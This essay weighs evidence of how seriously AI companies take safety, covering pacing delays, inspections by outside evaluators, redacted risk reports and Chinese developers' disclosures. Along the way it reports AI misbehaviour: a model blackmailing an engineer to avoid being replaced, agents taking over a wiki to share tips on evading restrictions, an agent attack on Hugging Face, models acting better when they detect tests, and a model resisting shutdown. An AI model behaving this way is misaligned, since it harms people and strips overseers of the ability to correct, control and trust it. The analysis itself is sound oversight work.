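The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it would use the time to better protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted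 the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, including some senior leaders of its capabilities research.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that.

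Anthropic may not lose the full six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving the next model's design during the delay, and a better-aligned model may need fewer fixes later. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the current models remain available, so Anthropic loses no immediate sales.

Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19 after raising $81 billion, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news could explain the rise, but the shares would probably have fallen if most investors had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay.

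Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November. Amodei announced the delay on the last day of that month, and a company whose chips or data had arrived late could have given the same explanation. His account is more believable because Anthropic is now a public company, so investors could sue if he had knowingly misled them about why its next product was late. More than 100 people changing jobs would also be hard to invent, since their colleagues would know whether it had happened.

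The pretraining delay is probably the strongest evidence of care in either essay. A careless company could have kept to its schedule without much criticism, because nothing had just gone wrong and no competitor had agreed to wait.

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays".

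The release pause costs Anthropic revenue, but the company decides when the classifiers are good enough. It may also have expected the government to object to an earlier release. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times circumstances force it to act in ways that are not obvious.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

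Anthropic's other new commitment deals with recursive self-improvement directly. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic can still use its previous model during those two weeks, so research slows down but doesn't stop. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, waiting *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. For example, if the new model doubles the speed, the team spends 14 days on work it could have done in 7, so it loses 7 days.

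Anthropic does not appear to publish how long its development cycle is, so the table assumes six months, or 182 days, between frontier models. It compares the 14-day wait with the wait Amodei wants the law to require, which would start at 60 to 90 days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day (1% of the cycle) | 5 days (3%) | 8 days (4%) |
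| 40% | 4 days (2%) | 17 days (9%) | 26 days (14%) |
| 100% | 7 days (4%) | 30 days (16%) | 45 days (25%) |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. If two generations of models had produced all of that gain, each would have sped up research by about 40%. AI accounted for only part of the gain, so the true figure may be lower. With a cycle of three months instead of six, every percentage in the table would double.

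The statistician Olle Häggström found the wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by 84 days, but he deliberately assumes that no progress happens during each wait. If each wait delays progress by only four days, as in the middle row, the six would postpone the loss of control by 24 days.

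Häggström also objects that Amodei considers 60 to 90 days appropriate but won't adopt it unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. This puts him on the supporters' side of a recent debate about whether AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

A wait could be too short to prevent a disaster and still show that the company cared. However, this 14-day wait is also easy for a careless company to copy. The company might lose nothing if it used the time for tests it would have run anyway before relying on the model. It would also decide for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

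Amodei described the wait modestly, as an experiment and a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. This modesty makes his description more believable but the commitment weaker, because a company can end an experiment without breaking its word. A published schedule for lengthening the wait would be harder to abandon quietly.

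### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on the gap in capability between humans and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

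Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's results, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

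Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Almost any executive would say the same, and OpenAI could always deny that a particular model surrendered control. Constantin points out that their post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It would therefore be hard for anyone to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise.

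Amodei made a similar promise in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell whether this condition has been met, because it depends on what the company believes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the perplexity proposal on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much more capable. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

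His objections are sound, but a careful company worried that the limit wouldn't work could have made them, and so could a careless one that preferred no limit. Outsiders could better tell the two apart by whether the company later accepted a stricter measure, especially one on which it scored worse than its competitors.

The published figures are more informative than the offers. An AI company rarely releases this kind of data, because it helps rivals see how quickly the company is improving. OpenAI published its figures with no guarantee that others would do the same, and Anthropic published its own within two weeks. Neither company risked much, but the exchange shows that a leading lab will sometimes respond to a competitor's disclosure by making one too.

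### When "we will if others do" is informative

An offer to slow down if others do can be reasonable, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

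Some companies may see it differently. The table shows how three kinds of company might rank the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Company | Both slow down | It races, its rival slows | Both race | It slows, its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Careless and willing to cheat | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Careless and confident of winning | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A careful company and a careless one will both race if their rivals do, so outsiders can't tell that a company is careless just because it keeps racing. Only the careful company will slow down if its rival does, so outsiders would learn most from what a company does after a competitor has actually slowed down.

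Anthropic's pretraining delay could become a test of this kind. Altman and Hassabis both endorsed slower development in September. If their companies believe that Anthropic is waiting and respond by speeding up, those endorsements will look much weaker. But a six-week delay gives them little time to respond, and they may doubt that Anthropic has given up much.

All three kinds of company can make the same conditional offer until a competitor slows down. The company that is confident of winning doesn't want anyone to accept, but it may think that's unlikely. If an agreement would cost it $20 billion and the publicity from proposing one is worth $1 billion, it will make the offer when it thinks the chance of an agreement is below 5%. A conditional offer is therefore more informative when others are likely to accept it and the company would then have to keep its word.

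The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every leading developer to agree. Competition law makes agreement even less likely. A company that wanted its offer to fail could rely on these obstacles, while one that wanted it to succeed would try to remove them, for example by asking for a law that binds every developer. Amodei has asked for such a law, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements. Both requests would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the companies backed specific limits on their own next models.

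An effectively enforced law would also make sincerity less important. The company willing to cheat would accept the law, because it would rather both companies slow down than both race. Once the law was in force, the company would have to slow down whether it was careful or not.

A company can also make a conditional offer more credible by acting first. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses some of its work, and other developers then pause theirs while they investigate. The first developer pauses before it knows whether the others will, so it gives something up even if they refuse. According to the paper, the scheme would have to avoid violating competition law.

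A conditional pledge needs to be specific about both the condition and the response. When Anthropic published its estimate that safety work used 6% of its research computing, it said it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown. That expectation would be met whether the share rose to 7% or to 30%.

Anthropic could make a much clearer offer by building on the 14-day wait. For example, it could promise to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a 14-day wait and let outside evaluators confirm it. Its competitors would lose only a few days of research by accepting, so Anthropic would have to take seriously the possibility that they would.

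## Published research, test results and outside inspection

Competitors would be more likely to believe that a company had waited 60 days if an evaluator inside the company confirmed it. Such confirmation would also make most of what AI companies publish about safety easier to believe. Each company decides what goes into its research papers, incident reports and system cards (documents released with a new model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards). Amodei admits this in a passage quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He writes that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

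### What a publication costs

A company that publishes safety results has to pay for the work and may help its rivals or embarrass itself. The work is cheap by the industry's standards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of testing whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help build biological weapons. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. Before GPT-6 came out, he guessed that training it would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

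People at AI companies told Alexander that the full cost was about ten times higher, or 1%, mostly because of complexity, personnel and delay. That could be $250 million or more for a large model, but a careless company might still pay it to satisfy regulators and business customers. Outsiders therefore learn little from knowing that a company tests its models.

Publishing research and test results can hurt a company by helping its rivals. A paper on making models more reliable may improve competitors' products, and competitors can see from detailed test results how fast the company is advancing. But publishing also attracts researchers who want their work read. A company can give the same reason for secrecy whether it is protecting a valuable method or hiding a failure, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

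The largest cost of running tests and publishing the results is probably embarrassment. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue published a result that drove away 1% of its business, it would lose $500 million a year, or 20 times Alexander's $25 million for testing. It might also face lawsuits and stricter laws. A careless company could run the same tests as a careful one and avoid most of these losses by publishing only the favorable results.

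### Bad news about one's own model

Almost any company will publish good news about its model, so publishing it is weak evidence that the company is careful. Publishing bad news is stronger evidence because a careless company would have been more likely to leave it out.

The effect holds even if careless companies have more bad news to report. Suppose tests find a serious fault in 40% of careful companies' models and 60% of careless companies' models. Careful companies publish 80% of these faults and careless ones publish 20%. Then 32% of careful companies report a fault, compared with 12% of careless ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The remaining 68% of careful companies and 88% of careless ones report no serious faults. That ratio is about 0.8, so a clean report would be slight evidence that the company is careless.

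Comparing companies by their published test results assumes that they all look equally hard for faults. A company that never looks may honestly publish a clean report, because it knows of no faults to hide. Readers therefore need to know what a company tested as well as what it found.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the replacement shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic could have left this out without anyone outside noticing, and publishing it gave businesses a reason to hesitate before letting Claude read their email. But the result also brought publicity, made the model seem formidable and supported Anthropic's argument that AI is dangerous, so the disclosure carried some cost, but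 less than the headlines suggested.

OpenAI gave up more when it voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, because the attack was a failure of its own controls, but Hugging Face could have revealed it if OpenAI had not. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. Outside researchers discovered it later. The Hugging Face disclosure is much weaker evidence of openness now that outsiders know OpenAI held back the earlier episode.

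Bad news is most convincing when it concerns the company's own conduct. A report that a model is alarmingly capable can also serve as advertising, but a report that the company failed to notice what its AI agents were doing attracts few customers.

### Counting safety papers

Research papers are easier to count than to judge. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorts them into nine approaches.

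The total number of safety papers is a poor measure of how much the companies care about safety. A three-page note counts as much as a year's work by a large team, and a different definition of safety would give a different number. Companies may also keep good research secret so that attackers can't study their defenses. The count ends in mid-2024, before companies had AI agents that could do much of the work of writing a paper. Papers now take less effort to produce, so newer counts will be harder to interpret, just as well-written job applications have become less informative.

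The gaps in the research are more revealing. Delaney, Guest and Williams found few or no papers on several subjects that they thought companies had little commercial incentive to study, including the safety of many AI systems interacting. Two years later, a group of cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that had studied such interactions early would have sent a stronger signal than one that published another paper on making chatbots follow instructions, since customers will pay for chatbots that do that anyway.

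### When a safety score measures something else

A company can also publish a safety score that improves without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this safetywashing in a paper of that name. They calculated a general capability score for each of dozens of language models from its results on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that accounts for the most variation between models. They then measured how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlated with the capability score.

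Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, closely tracked how capable the model was. A more capable model would usually do better on these tests even if its developer had ignored safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some tests of bias, had little to do with capability. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

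For example, suppose a company's new model scores 75 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 60. If other models as capable as the new one score 74 on average, the company's safety work accounts for about one point of the 15-point gain. The company could still truthfully advertise all 15. Readers can correct for this if the company also publishes the model's results on tests of general ability, as most companies do.

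Since then, a second problem has become more serious, as models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing a finished model. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so a good score for behavior may again partly measure capability.

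### What inspectors can see

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The danger also depends on things a model test cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and what it does when one misbehaves. Apollo hopes to do this kind of inspection, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument is easy to check against the incident.

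According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. This access can bring some of a company's claims close to verifiable disclosure. If Anthropic reports that it ran a test and the model passed, an evaluator can look for the test, the result and any failed attempts that Anthropic left out.

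Anthropic has moved quickly since Amodei promised this access on September 12. Six days later, it named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October 15 the company had begun giving access to a team from METR, was working with the nonprofit SecureBio, and was talking to Hugging Face. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

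Anthropic made the promise on its own, but government pressure now makes it somewhat weaker evidence of care. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A careless company that signed would also have to let in an auditor or evaluator, though it could offer much less access.

METR's first large study at Anthropic shows that outside inspectors can learn a lot but have few staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They were equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the study took about half a person-year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted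 access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated from this study that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR could see material that readers of Anthropic's reports could not. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup from AI was significant but had not reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

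Anthropic's public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit, because METR could make these criticisms only after Anthropic gave it the private report.

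### Who chooses and pays the inspectors

For now, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also pays Accenture, which was already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For Anthropic, that is $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of its annual computing spending at its recent rate, so the money is a modest sacrifice. The choice of evaluator matters more. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it relies heavily on Claude and helps clients use AI, which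 gives it reasons not to find that Claude is dangerous.

METR took no payment for its study, although Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyze data. An evaluator that refuses company money can still have financial ties to AI developers. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy also bars any funding that would give a donor editorial control. Much of the donors' wealth is probably in company shares, so a damaging report could reduce how much they can donate.

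Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges, and its office is in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

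Publicity partly answers the last objection. If Anthropic expelled METR, people would notice and suspect the worst, so Anthropic's September promise does tie its hands to some extent. But Anthropic could more easily narrow METR's access gradually, and outsiders would then depend on METR to complain. Karpf's comparison with bank supervisors still applies, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or ask it to leave. Amodei has since asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, which would partly close this gap if the law also specified who selects them.

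Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company that shares its secrets with METR has to trust METR's defenses as well as its own. A careful company may therefore refuse an evaluator even if it has nothing to hide.

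### What inspectors may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

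Readers of the study therefore have to trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from flattering Anthropic and would lose much of its usefulness if caught doing so. METR is also more believable because it criticizes the risk report, just as a company is more believable when it reports bad news about itself. But other scientists can't check METR's estimate without the missing evidence, so outsiders can't repeat the study.

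Companies have given METR different amounts of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let it examine their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three investigators work in its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. OpenAI allowed a separate three-week review of how it monitors its own agents, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

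| Inspection in 2026 | Companies | What the public received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | A report, with no important redactions beyond those it notes | METR |
| Hugging Face attack, published in August | OpenAI | A report, with no important redactions beyond those it notes | METR |
| Monitoring of internal agents, July to August | OpenAI | A public account, while the 61-page report stayed internal | Rein and Kaufman |
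| Speed of AI research, August to October | Anthropic | A report without most of the best evidence | METR |

The inspections covered different subjects, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic is more secretive than OpenAI. Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is especially useful to competitors. A fair comparison would require METR to study the same subject at both companies under the same rules.

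### What agreeing to an inspection reveals

METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. OpenAI says it has also fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked those fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

It makes more sense to treat the gaps as evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than as proof that the company was careless. Its consent to inspection is separate evidence about how much it cares about safety. Companies that refuse inspection may have worse gaps that nobody has reported, and if people punish only the companies that let inspectors in, fewer will do so.

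How much a company reveals by agreeing to an inspection depends on what it expected to lose. Suppose agreeing gains a company 3 units of goodwill, and an embarrassing public report loses it 10. Inspectors would find embarrassing problems at 20% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones. The expected loss is 2 for a careful company and 6 for a careless one, so only the careful company agrees. If companies can suppress two-thirds of the embarrassing findings, the careless company's expected loss falls to 2 and it agrees too. An evaluator's right to publish therefore matters as much as its access.

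OpenAI's monitoring review began on July 21, in the same month that it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position badly needs to restore trust. If that made the goodwill worth 7 units instead of 3, even a careless company would have agreed to a review it couldn't censor. The four companies that opened their internal models to METR in February were under less pressure, so their consent is better evidence of care, though it doesn't help outsiders rank them, because all four agreed.

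Outsiders can learn more from what a company does after a bad report. OpenAI could let METR test the repaired system and publish whatever it finds, which would be risky if the repairs were superficial. Anthropic faces a similar choice each time METR reviews one of its risk reports. After reviewing the February 2026 report, METR expected Anthropic to change the public version (METR 2026). METR published its criticisms of the August report on November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's team access. If Anthropic now narrowed that access, outsiders could reasonably suspect it of punishing METR for the criticism.

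## What Chinese AI companies say and publish about safety

The four companies that let METR examine their internal models in early 2026 were all American. Chinese developers have shown outsiders much less. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), MiniMax and StepFun.

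SemiAnalysis counted a safety result only if it could match it to a specific model, so a company's general assurance that it tests everything would not have counted. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 releases had a published result that met this standard, 9 of them at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The other two rows of the table are calculated by subtraction.

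| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Apparently something about safety, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

Thorbecke writes that a safety report accompanied 3.6% of the releases, which is too generous, because most of those results came out after launch. Late results are least useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies and can fix a fault only for users who choose to install the new version.

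### What the count leaves out

SemiAnalysis counted publications, not tests. A company could have tested every one of its models privately and still appear in the bottom row.

The total also makes disclosure look rarer than it would if each major model counted once. The nine companies average about 95 of the 857 releases each because developers release many variants of the same model. If a company releases one model in eight sizes and publishes safety tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5% counted by release but 100% counted by model family. Many of the variants are probably too small to pose much danger, so a count limited to each company's most capable models would be more informative.

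No comparable count of American releases seems to exist. American companies would probably also fall well short of 100% if the count included every small variant released since 2021. The Chinese figures are good evidence that these nine companies rarely publish safety results, but they don't show how much more often American companies do.

Any count also depends on how one defines a safety result. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, includes three cybersecurity benchmarks in its evaluation of what the model can do as an agent. DeepSeek lists these tests beside its coding benchmarks, as measures of ability, but safety researchers could read a high score as a warning that the model would help attackers.

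Chinese researchers outside the companies publish more. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that most of the research groups are at universities. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. The papers show that Chinese developers could find local experts to test their models, but they are not evidence that the developers listen to those experts.

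### Executives who have spoken and executives who haven't

At five of the nine companies, the founder or chief executive appears to have made no public statement about frontier safety, meaning the dangers of the most capable models. One of these executives is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has been more open. He wrote a public letter in July 2026, and Thorbecke reports that he has since discussed recursive self-improvement, the process that most worries Amodei. Tang said it would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world".

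Like most of the American endorsements in September, Tang's remark is cheap talk, since it sets no limit on what Zhipu will build. Tang also risked less than Amodei, whom Trump was about to attack. In its account of the November meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese government called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI that is "always under human control", so a Chinese executive who asks for cooperation is agreeing with his government.

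Tencent presents recursive self-improvement as a selling point. When it announced its Hy4 model on November 4, it said the model was advancing into the next stage of the process and had already helped optimize the infrastructure for training smaller models. Less than eight weeks earlier, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down for fear of such work. The announcement was meant to impress customers, so it is weak evidence of how Tencent handles the danger internally.

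### Two signed pledges

Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies that signed promised to develop safety frameworks by February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Zhipu does not appear to have published one by then. Nobody was responsible for penalizing companies that missed the deadline, so the promise did little to constrain them.

Zhipu came closer in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. Three of its employees and five people from Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of powerful open-weight models. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

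The framework is stricter than it looks because a developer has to judge the model an attacker could make from the weights. Attackers can remove safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can even ask the model to write them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try to remove a model's safeguards themselves before releasing it. They also conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

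The framework is a weaker signal about Zhipu. It makes recommendations to developers in general, and Zhipu doesn't promise to follow them. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could cope. Honest people could easily disagree about that. The framework does borrow more specific red lines from an earlier one by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, including some for loss of control. But it doesn't analyze how open weights affect loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that they make it more likely.

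In December 2024, companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed the second pledge, a set of safety commitments made through a Chinese national industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about safety. The SemiAnalysis count suggests that openness remained rare, but it can't show whether the pledge had any effect, because its total includes releases from before December 2024. The promise to be more open is also very hard to break, since a company that had published nothing could keep it by releasing one page.

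### Tencent's 81-page system card

In the autumn of 2026, Tencent released an 81-page system card for Hy4 that included independent tests for the most serious risks. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to do this.

Tencent can't recover the money it spent up front on testing and writing, so the card is mainly a sunk cost, and a small one for a company of Tencent's size. The card is more informative because it was the first, and the next company to publish an 81-page card will deserve less credit for it. Suppose that while such cards are unusual, 30% of careful Chinese developers and 5% of careless ones would publish one. The likelihood ratio is then 6. If customers come to expect a card and the shares rise to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

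The timing reduces the credit somewhat. Tencent (2026) had open-sourced a preview of Hy4 on August 28, almost ten weeks before it announced the finished model, and it could not withdraw the preview whatever outside testers found later. In the November announcement, Tencent said that it would release the system card and the final model's weights "in the coming days". Under SemiAnalysis's rules, a card that appears days after launch is late, but this one may still have come in time for the most important decision, whether to publish the final weights.

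Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent says it trained Hy4 on defensive security data. Filtering training data suits open-weight models. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defenses available, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. An attacker can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

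A model that is worse at hacking is probably also worse at some legitimate security work, so Tencent may lose customers for as long as it sells Hy4. This is an installment cost, which Tencent can't escape without training the model further. The cost may be low, however, because Tencent's announcement promotes Hy4 for office work, financial analysis, game development and scientific research, and few customers in those fields need a model that can break into computers.

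Most of that announcement is about performance. It also reports that Hy4 has a hallucination rate of 7.2%, down from 12.95% for the preview. Only the broadest definition of safety work would include that improvement.

### DeepSeek's outside test

DeepSeek's founder may be silent, but the company paid Concordia AI to test the August version of its V4 Pro model, including whether it could escape human control. The terms were unusually favorable to the evaluator. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

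The results, published on November 26, were mixed. The August version was substantially safer than the April one and had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. But Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the model resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) adds that users can bypass the safeguards. These unfavorable findings make the report more believable.

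The fee is a small sunk cost. DeepSeek also tied its hands to some extent by giving up any veto, since Concordia could have complained publicly if DeepSeek had tried to block the report. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted most of the best evidence in METR's study. But METR had worked with confidential data inside Anthropic, while Concordia tested a finished model, so DeepSeek had fewer trade secrets to protect. For the same reason, readers of the report learn little about how DeepSeek supervises its own AI agents or decides what to release.

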